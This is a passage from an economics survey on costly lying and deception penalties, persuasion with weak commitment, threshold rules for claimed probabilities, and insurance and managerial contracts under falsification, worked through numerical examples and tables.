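Sanesi and Vaccari then add an opponent who also knows the state, wants the receiver to say no, and reports at the same time. In the equilibrium they study, both senders tell the truth when the state is far from 0. Near 0, each randomises between the truth and an exaggeration, and the receiver weighs the two claims against each other. If the senders are symmetric, he sides with the sender whose claim is further from 0.

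They prove that in this symmetric case the receiver does better than with one sender and the lowest threshold. If the opponent in the example gains 1 from a no and has the same λ of 4, the receiver's loss falls from 0.016 to 0.0035. He now makes mistakes in both directions, but fewer overall. With a single sender and a threshold of 0.5, though, he would lose nothing.

However, the example raises a doubt about this equilibrium. Suppose the advocate claims 0.1 and the opponent claims −0.2. Under the rule, the receiver says no. The state could be 0.1, with an honest advocate and a lying opponent. It can't be −0.2 with an honest opponent and a lying advocate, because an advocate who lied in that state would have claimed at least 0.2 to win. Both could also be lying about a state close to 0, and in the equilibrium such pairs of claims are more likely when the state is positive. The evidence therefore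 favours yes. If the receiver ignored the opponent and said yes whenever the advocate's claim was positive, he would lose only 0.0026. Sanesi and Vaccari use this simpler rule as a floor for what the receiver can earn, yet in the example he earns less than that in their equilibrium. At least here, the receiver isn't responding as well as he could, and the comparison between one sender and two needs a different argument.

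The other main result, that a second sender helps if his penalty for misreporting is large enough, is better supported. An opponent who gains 1 from a no will never lie by more than 1/√λ. A receiver who followed the opponent's report could therefore go wrong only when the state was within that distance of 0, and his average loss would be at most 1/(2λ). Once the opponent's λ exceeds 32, this is less than the 0.016 the receiver loses with one sender, however the rest of the game is played. The opponent helps the receiver because he has to be nearly honest, and this argument doesn't depend on his opposite bias.

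Better decisions for the receiver don't always raise the total payoff. With one sender and a threshold of 0.25, lying lowers the receiver's average payoff by 0.016 compared with full disclosure but raises the sender's by 0.042 after penalties, so their total rises. If there is also an opponent who loses 1 from every yes, the extra 12.5 yeses in 100 lower his average payoff by 0.125, and the total for all three falls. Sanesi and Vaccari prove results in both directions, depending on how strongly each side cares.

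### Penalizing lies and penalizing deception

If inflation doesn't mislead anyone, a regulator might prefer to penalize deception and leave false statements alone. *Truth and Deception* compares the two penalties when the language itself is imperfect. The sender knows the state s, but the message that counts as literally true is s + x, where x is noise that she also sees. A job applicant's ability is s, for example, and her honest list of grades and employers is s + x, which includes some luck. She gains 1 for each unit by which the receiver's estimate of the state rises, and she incurs two penalties:

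lying penalty = λ(m − s − x)²

deception penalty = δ(receiver's estimate − s)²

The paper writes c/2 and e/2 for what are λ and δ here. It also lets the sender's information be imperfect and uses λ for the precision of that information. Here her information is perfect, and s and x each have a variance of 1.

If δ is 0, the sender cares about s and x only through their sum. She reports s + x plus a constant, and since half of the variation in her message is noise, the receiver raises his estimate by only β = 1/2 for each extra unit she claims. Her marginal gain from exaggerating is therefore β and her marginal penalty is 2λ times the exaggeration, so she inflates by β/(2λ), which is 0.5 when λ = 1/2. A higher λ reduces the inflation but doesn't help the receiver, because the noise in her message stays the same.

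A deception penalty gives her a reason to filter out the noise, because a message that contains x pushes the receiver's estimate away from s. The receiver's response β then solves

δβ² + (2λ − δ)β − λ = 0

With λ and δ both 1/2, this becomes β² + β − 1 = 0, so β is 0.618. The sender now passes on only about 72 percent of the noise, and the receiver's remaining uncertainty falls from 0.5 to 0.28. But inflation rises from 0.5 to 0.618, because the receiver responds more strongly to a more informative message, so each unit of exaggeration gains the sender more.

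| λ | δ | Receiver's response (β) | Inflation | Receiver's remaining uncertainty | Sender's average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.133 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.990 | 99 | 0.0001 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |

The lying penalty keeps the sender close to the literal language, including its errors, so raising it from 0.5 to 2 reduces inflation but leaves the receiver less well informed. The deception penalty leaves him better informed but encourages her to exaggerate, and she then incurs the lying penalty for doing so.

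How much the receiver learns depends only on the ratio of δ to λ, so he learns equally much in the last two rows. With a tiny lying penalty, the sender makes enormous claims and loses 49, whereas with a heavy deception penalty and a moderate lying penalty she loses about 1. If λ is exactly 0, the linear equilibrium breaks down because nothing ties the message to the state, and the receiver learns nothing from it. The sender can then only say which of several ranges the state lies in, as in cheap talk, and the ranges become finer as δ rises. When they are fine enough to give the receiver nearly full information, her loss in the example is about 0.89, slightly less than the 1 she loses with the best moderate lying penalty. The ranking reverses if the state varies more or the language is less noisy. The paper leaves open whether equilibria that combine the two kinds of message would do better.

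It also adds a third penalty, which depends on lying and deceiving at the same time and reduces the punishment for a false statement that misleads nobody. Combined with a heavy deception penalty, this can bring the receiver close to full information while the sender's average penalty shrinks towards 0. Taken literally, the extra term sometimes pays the sender, so the result is more useful as an argument for leniency towards harmless falsehoods than as a schedule of fines. A court or regulator would also find the deception penalty harder to apply, because it would have to know what the receiver came to believe and what the sender knew.

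Noise in the language can help communication. In Bertomeu (2026), *Private Languages*, the sender's cost depends on how far her claim is from a private reference point, such as the output of an analyst's own valuation model. Senders with the same information but different reference points make different claims, which fills in gaps like the one between 0.90 and 1 in the budget example. Senders may still bunch at the highest or lowest claim if there is one. A small cost can again bring the receiver close to full information, though claims are then heavily inflated. When the sender's and receiver's interests are very close, Bertomeu finds that both prefer cheap talk alone to cheap talk with a costly number added, which may be why some organisations rely on informal advice.

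## Theory: departing from an announced test or an expected message

The penalties so far have mostly depended on how far a claim is from the truth. A sender can also incur a penalty if she announces how she will test the cases she reports on, then reports a result other than the one she got.

### A test with two results

Suppose the platform announces a test that every good product and some bad products pass. A product that fails is bad, and a share q of the products that pass are good. If 25 of 100 products are good, 25/q products pass. The platform privately sees each result and reports "pass" or "fail". If it reports a pass for a product that failed, it incurs a penalty of λq², which is λ times the squared difference between the probabilities that a product is good given a pass (q) and given a fail (0). None of the papers discussed here solves this case, so the figures below are a new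 calculation.

If customers buy after every reported pass, a false pass gains the platform 1. It reports honestly only if λq² is at least 1, which means

q ≥ 1/√λ

At λ = 4 this allows q = 1/2, so the platform can use the test that matches its binding rule and earn 1/2. For λ between 1 and 4 that test is too lax, and the platform sets a stricter one with q = 1/√λ. It then sells 25√λ of every 100 products and earns √λ/4. At λ = 2.25, for example, two-thirds of the passing products are good, and the platform sells 37.5 of every 100 products and earns 0.375. At λ = 1 only good products pass, and it earns 0.25.

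The platform could instead keep the lax test, but customers would then have to buy with probability only λ/4 after a pass. This would earn the platform λ/8, or 0.28 at λ = 2.25. The platform would earn the same from either method under a proportional penalty. Under a squared penalty, it earns more from the stricter test, because doubling q quadruples the penalty for a false pass but only halves the number of passes.

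At λ = 4 the platform earns 0.5 with the announced test, compared with 0.414 when it announced no test and the penalty depended on miscalibration. It earns less without the test because the miscalibration penalty averages the cases before squaring the gap, so a few false claims create only a small gap, where the quadratic penalty is nearly flat. Suppose the platform adds ten bad products to a list of 50, half of them good, and claims that each product has a 1/2 chance of being good. The true chance falls to 41.7 percent. A gap of 8.3 points on 60 products adds up to a penalty of only 1.7, against ten extra sales. With an announced test, each of those ten products has failed, so reporting it as a pass is a misstatement of 50 points. Ten penalties of 4 × 0.25 add up to 10, which cancels the gain.

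This penalty takes more information to impose. An auditor can measure miscalibration by comparing claims with outcomes, but he needs the original test results to catch a false pass.

The platform sometimes earns more without an announced test. At λ = 4/3 it earns 0.333 without the test and 0.289 with it, and the two payoffs are equal at λ = 2.25. Without a test, the platform can gain credibility by exaggerating, which it cannot do if it may say only "pass" or "fail". Suppose the platform announces a test but may then state any probability m, at a cost of λ(m − q)², where q is the probability that the result justifies. At λ = 2.25 it can announce the lax test and claim a chance of 2/3 for each passing product, although the true chance is 1/2. This costs only 2.25 × 1/36 = 0.0625 per passing product. The same claim for a failed product would cost 2.25 × 4/9 = 1, so the platform doesn't make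 it. The platform sells 50 products in 100 and earns 0.469.

| λ | Chance that a passing product is good, strict test | Payoff, "pass" or "fail" only | Payoff, lax test and any claim | Payoff, no announced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 4/3 | 0.866 | 0.289 | 0.411 | 0.333 |
| 2.25 | 0.667 | 0.375 | 0.469 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.433 | 0.491 | 0.396 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.414 |

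Customers prefer the strict test. At λ = 2.25 they gain 0.125 per product from it and nothing from the lax one, because they know that the true figure is 1/2 when the claim is 2/3.

### When the sender reports what she found

Nguyen and Tan study the general problem, in which the cost of a message depends on both the result and the message. In the version published in 2021, they give sufficient conditions for full communication in the sender's preferred equilibrium and find that many commonly studied communication games satisfy them. Under full communication, the sender reports whatever the test found, though the test itself can still be lax.

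Honest reporting is best for the sender when the penalty for a false report satisfies the triangle inequality. Suppose a sender who gets result s always reports m and incurs the penalty. She could redesign the test so that it gives m wherever it used to give s, and then report honestly. The receiver would hear the same messages, and the sender would avoid the penalty. The triangle inequality ensures that she isn't tempted to report some third message, n, because the penalty for reporting n after s is at most the penalty for reporting m after s plus the penalty for reporting n after m. A fixed fine for every false report satisfies the inequality, and so does a penalty proportional to distance. A squared penalty doesn't, so the argument doesn't show that honest reporting is best in that case.

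The argument also assumes that the penalty depends on what the results are called, not on the beliefs they justify. Suppose the platform grades products from 0 to 100, and the penalty for changing a 0 to a 100 is λ. It can give 100 to every product that passes the lax test and 0 to the rest. Customers know that half of the products graded 100 are bad, but changing a 0 to a 100 still carries the largest possible penalty. The platform then reports honestly once λ reaches 1 and earns 1/2, whereas the belief-based penalty required λ = 4. In Eilat and Neeman's description of the model, the sender gains by attaching the beliefs she likes best to messages that are harder to mimic. A regulator who penalises altered grades therefore has to watch how generous the original grades are.

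When the conditions for full communication hold, Nguyen and Tan can account for the sender's lack of commitment by solving an ordinary persuasion problem with commitment in which the sender incurs a communication cost for each distribution of beliefs she wants to create. They apply the method to the design of tests and to lobbyists who produce information for policy-makers.

### A rule that binds only some of the time

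A sender may sometimes be unable to depart, rather than being penalized each time she does. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022), the sender announces a reporting rule that an institution follows with probability χ. Otherwise she sees the state and sends any message she likes, without penalty. The receiver doesn't know whether the institution followed the rule.

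In the platform example, the announced rule binds with probability χ, and otherwise the platform recommends everything. Suppose the rule recommends only good products. Of 100 products, customers then hear recommendations for the 25 good ones and for 75(1 − χ) bad ones. They buy if at most 25 of the recommended products are bad, so χ must be at least 2/3. At exactly 2/3, the platform sells 50 products and earns 1/2, the full commitment payoff. For higher χ, it can relax the announced rule and still earn 1/2. Just below 2/3, for example at 65 percent, nobody buys after any recommendation, and the platform earns 0.

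Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a collapse of trust and prove that one occurs for some prior and some χ whenever commitment has any value to the sender. Drops at χ = 1 occur only in special cases, so results that assume full commitment usually still hold when commitment is slightly in doubt.

Their main example shows a different effect. A head of state wants a firm to invest and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The economy is good or bad with equal probability. A large investment, which counts as 2, earns the firm 1 in a good economy and −1 in a bad one. A small investment, which counts as 1, earns 3/4 in a good economy and −1/4 in a bad one. The firm makes the large investment if it believes the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, the small one if that probability is at least 1/4 but below 3/4, and no investment if it is below 1/4.

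If the bank is fully independent, the leader asks for a vague report that leaves the firm's belief at 3/4 or 1/4 with equal probability. Average investment is 3/2, compared with 1 without a report. The firm gains nothing from the report, since its expected profit is 1/4 either way.

Now suppose the leader can overrule the bank one time in three. The vague report no longer works, because the firm would receive the good message too often to believe it. The leader instead commissions a fully revealing report, which lets the bank disclose bad news in full so that the firm will believe good news. After good news, the firm allows for interference and its belief is 3/4. It makes the large investment with probability 2/3 and invests nothing otherwise. Average investment falls to 4/3, but the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

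| Chance that the bank is independent (χ) | Leader's best average investment |
|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1 |
| 2/3 to 3/4 | 2χ |
| 3/4 and above | 3/2 |

The strict test in the platform example is similar in that a sender with less control over her reports gives more information. But that test gets laxer smoothly as λ rises, whereas here the leader's payoff jumps by a third of a unit at χ = 2/3.

### Tests that nobody sees

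An announced test helps only if the receiver knows which test the sender ran. Escudé's sender runs hers in secret. In the earlier example, her ideal test leads to a belief of 0 or 0.8. But if her certificate requires a belief of only 0.5, she can run a laxer test unnoticed and raise her chance of getting the certificate from 31 to 50 percent. So the receiver assumes she only just met the certificate's minimum.

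Who benefits then depends on which certificates are available. If the platform could prove that a product was good with probability at least 1/2, it would run exactly the lax test and earn its commitment payoff. If it could prove only that a product was certainly good, it would find every good product, sell 25 in 100 and leave customers with all the gains they could get from full disclosure. Escudé shows more generally that the sender gets her commitment payoff if every finding can be told apart from every lower one, and that she learns and reveals everything if only the best news can be certified.

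*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who announces one test in public, and can then run further tests in private and show only the results she likes. The receiver doesn't know how many tests she can run. The sender cannot earn her commitment payoff if the receiver is sufficiently uncertain about that number and if she would gain from selective disclosure after her ideal test.

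The platform has nothing to gain from a second, private test. After the lax test, each failing product is certainly bad, so no further test could help it, and each passing product sells anyway. The head of state can gain from one. If the vague report lowers the firm's belief to 1/4, a private test has a one in three chance of raising it to 3/4, and she can hide the result if it doesn't. A sender therefore has a reason to add a test later when the announced one leaves bad news vague, but not when it settles the bad cases completely.

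This appears to conflict with Arieli and Stewart's result that the sender earns her commitment payoff even though all her tests are private. Their main result does not restrict what the receiver concludes from an unexpected disclosure, so he can respond with the action the sender likes least. When they require his beliefs to respect the evidence, they need an extra condition, which is equivalent to the one in Dai and colleagues if the sender's payoffs are state-independent.

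### A rule of which only the totals are visible

Universities publish how many students got each grade, but outsiders cannot check how they awarded any particular grade. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) models this situation. The sender faces a quota like the one in the first section, which fixes how often she sends each message but not which cases get it. Her plan is credible if she cannot gain by changing which cases get which message while still meeting the quota.

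Two examples show that a sender's credibility depends on what she wants to sell. In both, 30 cases in 100 are good, the receiver accepts at a belief of 1/2, and the sender's best rule with commitment passes all 30 good cases and 30 bad ones. In the first, a used-car dealer gains 2 from any sale, while a car she keeps is worth 1 to her if it is good and 0 if it is bad. She can instead pass 60 bad cars and fail all 30 good ones without changing the number of passes and fails. This raises her average payoff from 1.2 to 1.5, and buyers who trust her get only bad cars. Swapping good cars for bad ones is profitable under any rule that leads to a sale, so nobody buys.

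In the second example, a school gains 2 when an employer hires a good student and 1 when he hires a weak one. The school would lose 1 by swapping a good student for a weak one, so the rule is credible.

The general condition is cyclical monotonicity. It holds if the sender can't raise her total payoff by arranging any set of cases in a circle and giving each one the outcome of the next. She then has no profitable reshuffling. With two cases, the rotation is a swap. A sender who cares only about the receiver's action, like the platform, always satisfies the condition, since a rotation doesn't change her total payoff. If the platform earned slightly more on bad products, perhaps because it wanted to clear old stock, it couldn't sell anything. Lin and Liu find the same problem in the market for lemons, Akerlof's 1970 model of trade in used cars whose quality only the seller knows. A seller who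 could commit would reveal the quality of every car, but if only her totals are visible, she can't credibly disclose anything useful.

Miscalibration penalties do almost the opposite. They punish a platform for making the same claim about worse products, but let it make a claim as often as it likes if the claim stays accurate. A dealer who swapped her cars would face a heavy penalty.

*Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* derives the restriction to fixed totals from repeated dealings with one receiver who counts messages. Suppose a shopkeeper considers 1,000 of the platform's products, and the plan allows 500 recommendations. Once the platform has used them up, he buys nothing more, even if the platform recommends it. If the platform recommends too few, he buys products it didn't recommend until he reaches 500. Over a long block, he has to override only a small share of the messages, near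 the end. The platform's payoff comes arbitrarily close to its commitment payoff, even if he never learns whether a product was good.

The weakness is in those last cases, where the shopkeeper buys a product he has just heard is bad. He loses a little by sticking to the plan, which the solution concept allows because it requires only that nobody can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by deviating. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos proved that without this allowance, when states are independent over time, repetition does not improve the payoff of a sender who cares only about the receiver's action. Whether quotas restore commitment depends on whether people follow a policy even when doing so is slightly unprofitable at the time.

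### Penalties for creating the wrong belief

A standard can exist even if nobody announces anything. In Eilat and Neeman's model, the standard is the belief that the expected message would have created. The sender's plan is credible if, for every state and every other message,

payoff from the expected message ≥ payoff from the other message − λ × distance between the two beliefs

(The paper writes α for λ.) The paper suggests thinking of the plan as a social norm, which a conscientious person dislikes using to mislead. It also mentions central bankers, politicians and the media, for whom the cost might be a loss of reputation.

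When the sender cares only about the receiver's action, the condition can be shown on a graph of her payoff as a function of the receiver's belief. With commitment, she can connect any points on the graph by a straight line and earn the height of the line at the prior. With cheap talk she can use only flat lines, and with a deception cost she can use any line whose slope is at most λ.

A useful line for the platform runs from belief 0, where nobody buys, to a belief q, where customers buy with probability ρ. Its slope is ρ/q, and its height at the prior is a quarter of its slope. The platform therefore earns at most λ/4 until it reaches its commitment payoff at λ = 2. The same bound holds under a proportional penalty for miscalibration, and the same plans achieve it.

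The sender's payoff never jumps as λ changes, unlike the payoff of a sender whose rule binds with probability χ. This depends on indifferent customers adjusting how often they buy. If they always bought at a belief of 1/2, the platform's payoff would jump from 0 to 1/4 at λ = 1. The payoff can still jump as the prior changes. At λ = 1, a platform whose customers start with a belief just below 1/2 earns about 1/2. A platform whose customers start at 1/2 earns 1, because it can sell without saying anything.

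A lower λ doesn't always make the sender more informative. Suppose the prior is still 1/4, but the sender's payoff is the square of the receiver's belief. With commitment she would reveal everything and earn 1/4. The line from belief 0 to belief q has a slope of q² / q = q, so at λ = 0.8 she cannot bring the receiver to certainty. Her best plan leads to beliefs of 0 and 0.8 and earns her 0.2. Staying credible forced the platform to reveal more than it wanted, but it forces this sender to reveal less. Eilat and Neeman prove that with two states, a convex payoff like this one and a receiver who is never indifferent, a lower cost of deception never helps either party.

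Their theorems assume that the distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so they don't cover a squared penalty. In the platform example the squared version is easy to solve because the condition becomes ρ ≤ λq², which is also the condition for honest reports of the two-result test. The platform therefore again earns √λ/4 for λ between 1 and 4, this time without announcing a test.

### Proportional and squared penalties for a biased adviser

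Eilat and Neeman also apply their cost to the budget example, where the sender wants spending of t + b and t is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. They measure the distance between two beliefs as the difference between their averages. Full revelation is credible if λ is at least 2b, the same condition as under a proportional penalty for false claims.

If λ is smaller, her best plan divides the range into intervals as in cheap talk, but with a bias of b − λ/2 instead of b. At b = 0.1, cheap talk allows two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". With λ = 0.1, her best plan uses three, with boundaries at 0.13 and 0.47.

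Proving that intervals are best takes some work, because a deception cost can also sustain plans that don't divide the states into intervals. In cheap talk, if a sender prefers a high message to a low one, so does every sender with a higher state. Here, two senders with nearly the same state may be expected to send different messages, and each sends her own because deviating is costly. Eilat and Neeman start from an arbitrary credible plan and rearrange it step by step into intervals, restoring credibility as they go. They show that each round raises the sender's payoff.

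With a squared penalty, full revelation fails at every λ. The sender's net gain from pretending that t is higher by D is

2bD − D² − λD²

which is positive whenever D is less than 2b/(1 + λ). A penalty for false claims has the same flat start, but there the sender could overstate by b/λ, and the receiver could subtract the inflation and learn t exactly. Inflation doesn't help here. If everyone expects it, it creates no false belief and carries no penalty, so the sender stays on the flat part of the curve however large her claims become.

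What the squared penalty can support is a coarser report. Suppose the sender says only which of several equal intervals contains t, and each has width w. The most tempted sender is at the top of an interval. If she names the next interval, spending rises by w, from w/2 below t to w/2 above it. Her loss from the spending falls by

(b + w/2)² − (b − w/2)² = 2bw

and her penalty is λw². Honesty therefore needs w ≥ 2b/λ. Longer jumps are less tempting, because the penalty grows faster than the gain.

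At b = 0.1 and λ = 1 the narrowest credible width is 0.2, which gives five messages. A sender with t = 0.2 wants spending of 0.3. If she honestly names the first interval, the receiver spends 0.1 and she loses 0.04. If she names the second, he spends 0.3, exactly what she wants, but she incurs a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04. She is just willing to be honest. No plan with six intervals works at this λ, because every interval except the lowest has to be at least 0.2 wide. (When λ is below 1, unequal intervals that widen towards the top can allow more messages than equal ones.)

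| Penalty (b = 0.1) | λ | Credible messages | Receiver's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cheap talk) | 0 | 2 | 0.031 |
| Proportional | 0.1 | 3 | 0.016 |
| Proportional | 0.2 | one for every t | 0 |
| Squared | 1 | 5 | 0.0033 |
| Squared | 2 | 10 | 0.0008 |
| Squared | 10 | 50 | 0.00003 |

The rows for the squared penalty come from the calculation above and use equal intervals. The receiver already knows t to within 0.1 at λ = 1, so the penalty's flat start does him little harm once λ is moderately high. The sender would also gain from more precision. Her average loss is the receiver's error plus b², so she would prefer to reveal t exactly if he could trust her to.

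## Theory: receivers who fix their rule in advance

In most of the models so far, the receiver hears a claim and then does whatever suits him best. Insurers, examiners, regulators and lenders often publish a rule first, so the sender chooses her claim knowing how they will respond to each one. Committing to a rule helps a receiver who would otherwise face several equilibria. In the yes-or-no example of the section on single numbers, the receiver would have liked a high threshold but had no way to select it. If he can commit, he can announce that threshold in advance.

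### A bar above the threshold

Lovén and Tarkoma study this case for claimed probabilities. The sender privately knows the probability q that her project will succeed, and the receiver wants to approve it if q is at least 0.5. The sender gains 1 from approval. Under the Brier score, her average penalty for claiming m is λ(m − q)², as derived earlier.

Suppose λ is 25. If the receiver approved every claim of 0.5 or more, a sender would be willing to overstate by up to 0.2, since 25 × 0.2² = 1, and every project with a q above 0.3 would get through. He can avoid this by moving the bar up by the same 0.2:

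bar = threshold + 1/√λ = 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7

A sender with q = 0.6 claims 0.7, incurs a penalty of 0.25 and gains 0.75 overall. At q = 0.5 the penalty is 1, which cancels the gain from approval, and at 0.45 it is 1.56, so nobody below 0.5 gains by claiming 0.7. Senders between 0.5 and 0.7 all claim 0.7, and everyone else tells the truth. The receiver approves exactly the projects he would approve if he could see q, although many of the claims are false.

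The receiver has to stick to the rule, though, even when that means refusing a sender who deserves approval, such as one with q = 0.65 who honestly claims 0.65. If he approved that claim, a sender with q = 0.45 could make it too, for a penalty of exactly 1.

Lovén and Tarkoma call the bar the reserve, like the reserve price in an auction. An auctioneer needs to know how bidders' valuations are distributed to set the best reserve price, but this receiver needs to know only his own threshold, the scoring rule and λ. If he is wrong about λ, though, he can approve or reject the wrong projects. With the bar at 0.7, he approves projects from 0.45 up if λ is really 16, and rejects those between 0.5 and about 0.53 if it is really 36.

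Such a bar exists only if it is no higher than 1, which under the Brier score requires

λ ≥ 1/(1 − threshold)²

or 4 in the example. Under the logarithmic score a bar exists at any λ above 0, because the penalty for a false claim of certainty is infinite.

If λ is too low, the receiver can still sort correctly by approving only some of the senders who claim certainty. At λ = 2, a sender with q = 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.5 for claiming certainty, so an approval probability of 0.5 is just low enough to deter senders with lower q. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this is the best rule among those that never approve a project below the threshold, but it can do worse than a rule that accepts some bad projects. If all values of q are equally likely and the receiver gains q − 0.5 from each approval, it earns him 0.0625, while approving every claim of certainty would earn him 0.104.

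### How steep the rule must be

With a bar at exactly 0.7, the receiver must refuse 0.699 and approve 0.700, which few committees could manage. The receiver can instead let the chance of approval rise gradually. For a claim m between 0.5 and 0.7, the chance can't exceed λ(m − 0.5)², or senders just below 0.5 would make that claim. It must also reach 1 at 0.7, the highest claim that a sender just above 0.5 is willing to make. At the bar, the slope of that limit is 2√λ, which is 10 in the example. A rule whose chance of approval rises in a straight line from 0 at 0.6 to 1 at 0.7 has the same slope and sorts perfectly. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no rule with a gentler slope does.

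Suppose the chance of approval rises from 0 at a claim of 0.5 to 1 at 0.7, a slope of 5. Most senders near the threshold then overstate by 0.1. A sender with q = 0.48 claims 0.58 and is approved 40 percent of the time, while one with q = 0.55 claims 0.65 and is approved only 75 percent of the time. These mistakes do little harm because the projects involved hardly matter to the receiver either way. If all values of q are equally likely, the mistakes lower his payoff by 1 percent of what perfect sorting would earn. Near the required slope, the smallest possible loss shrinks with the cube of the shortfall.

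A higher λ therefore reduces the inflation but requires a steeper rule. The rule also needs a corner at the bar, because if it levelled off smoothly, a sender could claim slightly less and reduce her penalty with almost no effect on her chance of approval.

### What it would take to get honest claims

No rule of this kind can both sort the projects and keep the claims honest, because if one claim is more likely to win approval than another, the sender has a reason to shift her report towards it. To achieve both, the receiver would have to charge an approved sender a fee equal to the full value of approval. She would then gain nothing from approval and would maximise her score. He would make the same decisions as before, so Lovén and Tarkoma conclude that the fee makes the message honest but has no other benefit.

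That is true for a receiver who looks only at whether a claim clears the bar, but not if other people use the number, such as a clinician who reads a triage score or an insurer who turns it into a premium. They need a corrected figure and can't recover one from a claim of 0.7, because everyone from 0.5 to 0.7 makes that claim. Lovén and Tarkoma's main application is an AI system that states its confidence and gets permission to act without human review. The overseer there would have to know λ, which depends on how the developers trained the system.

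The bar also resembles an older result in mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for the best rule to give people with private information. Work in this field usually starts from the revelation principle, under which any outcome a rule achieves can also be achieved by a rule that gets everyone to report truthfully. Green and Laffont showed in 1986 that this can fail when some people cannot make some reports. Suppose projects have grades 1, 2 and 3, a sender can overstate by at most one grade, and the receiver wants grades 2 and 3. If he approves only claims of 3, a sender with a 2 can claim a 3 but a sender with a 1 can't, so the receiver approves exactly the projects he wants. To get the same projects with truthful reports, he would have to approve claims of 2, and then a sender with a 1 would claim a 2.

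The revelation principle holds in Green and Laffont's setting if, whenever one type can pose as a second and the second can pose as a third, the first can also pose as the third. This is the triangle inequality for lies that cost either nothing or an infinite amount.

### Payments that rise with the claim

An insurer has to decide whether to pay a claim and how much. Picard (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud*, distinguishes two ways of modelling this problem. Under costly state verification, the insurer can pay for an investigation to learn the true loss. Under costly state falsification, the insurer never learns the true loss, and the expense of making a false claim look real restrains the claimant.

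A claimant with a loss of x can claim m at a cost of λ(m − x)² in effort and doctored paperwork. If the insurer pays a share s of each extra dollar claimed, she exaggerates by s/(2λ), the point at which the next dollar claimed costs her as much as it brings in. Everyone exaggerates by the same amount, so the insurer can subtract the resulting overpayment from the fixed part of the payment. He can't recover the s²/(4λ) that each claimant spends on exaggerating. He can prevent that spending only by setting s to 0 and paying the same whatever the loss, which leaves the claimant with the risk she wanted to insure.

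The table shows this calculation for λ = 1, with amounts in thousands of dollars, assuming that bearing a share 1 − s of the loss is as bad for her as losing $1,000 × (1 − s)².

| Share of each extra dollar paid | Exaggeration | Spent on exaggerating | Cost of uninsured risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.8 | $400 | $160 | $40 | $200 |
| 1 | $500 | $250 | $0 | $250 |

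The best such contract pays 80 cents on the dollar and allows $400 of inflation per claim. Crocker and Morgan (1998), in *Is Honesty the Best Policy?*, solve the general problem for an insurer who can see that a loss occurred but not how large it was. Their contract also overpays small losses, underpays large ones, and allows some inflation.

In *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies*, Crocker and Tennyson (2002) use this to predict that insurers should pay less at the margin where exaggeration is easier. They tested the prediction on injury claims from car accidents, which numbered nearly 13,000 according to the University of Michigan Business School's *Study Shows Insurers Underpay Claims To Discourage Fraud*. For each extra dollar of financial loss claimed, insurers paid about 71 cents for sprains, which are hard to verify, and 78 cents for injuries such as fractures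 and burns. They paid 71 cents when the claim included lost wages and 80 cents when it didn't.

The pattern fits the theory, but it would also appear if adjusters had no fixed rule and disbelieved part of every sprain claim. Claimants still had an incentive to exaggerate, because an extra dollar claimed brought $1.02 for sprains and $1.54 for other injuries once payments for pain and suffering are included. The theory also doesn't describe all insurance. *Ex post Moral Hazard in Crop Insurance* finds that payments in the American crop insurance programme look more like the verification model, though it warns that farmers may be able to deceive the loss adjusters.

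Managers' pay raises the same difficulty. In Crocker and Slemrod's *The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation* (2006), shareholders see only the earnings a manager reports, not her effort or the firm's true earnings. The first dollar of misreporting costs her almost nothing, so any bonus that rises with reported earnings leads her to inflate them. A fixed salary would remove her reason to misreport, but also her reason to work. Crocker and Slemrod conclude that shareholders have to tolerate some manipulation. If effort a raises earnings by a and costs her a²/2, and misreporting costs her the square of the overstatement, the best bonus that is a constant share of reported earnings pays two-thirds of them. She then overstates earnings by 1/3, and the surplus is 1/3, compared with 1/2 if she couldn't misreport. Shares in the firm would reward only real earnings, but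 Crocker and Slemrod assume that she can't afford to buy the whole firm.

### When the best contract is honest

*Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) gives simple conditions under which the best contract involves no falsification. The contract is between a party whose income is certain and a risk-averse party whose income is uncertain. For a broad class of falsification costs, the payment under the best contract without falsification is constant over a low range of reported incomes, then rises by less than one for one with reported income. In general, the best contract may involve some falsification, but not at the highest incomes.

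Lauzier (2021), in *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts*, studies an entrepreneur who can secretly borrow money and add it to the firm's profit before her financier sees it. The best contract gives her no reason to do this if the cost is proportional to the amount, but sometimes gives her a reason to if the cost is convex, meaning that each extra dollar costs more than the last.

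Suppose profit is 1, 2 or 3, and the contract pays her 2.8 if the financier sees a profit of 3 and nothing otherwise. Raising the apparent profit costs 1.2 per step. With a true profit of 2, she raises it one step and keeps 1.6. With a true profit of 1, she raises it two steps and keeps 0.4. The financier can instead offer a contract that pays 0.4, 1.6 and 2.8 for profits of 1, 2 and 3. She keeps the same amount in each case, so her incentive to work is unchanged. She also no longer gains by raising the apparent profit, so nobody wastes money on secret loans.

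Suppose one step still costs 1.2 but two steps cost 3. With a true profit of 1 she no longer cheats, and gets nothing. If the financier replaces the contract with one that pays what she ends up with under the old one, it pays 0, 1.6 and 2.8. But then reporting 2 instead of 1 costs her 1.2 and brings 1.6, so she cheats after a bad result and gains 0.4. Because she now gets more for failing, she has less reason to work. If effort makes bad results rare enough, it can be better to keep the old contract and accept occasional manipulation. In Guo and Shmaya's model, which has a squared penalty, the honest replacement also created an incentive for a new small lie.

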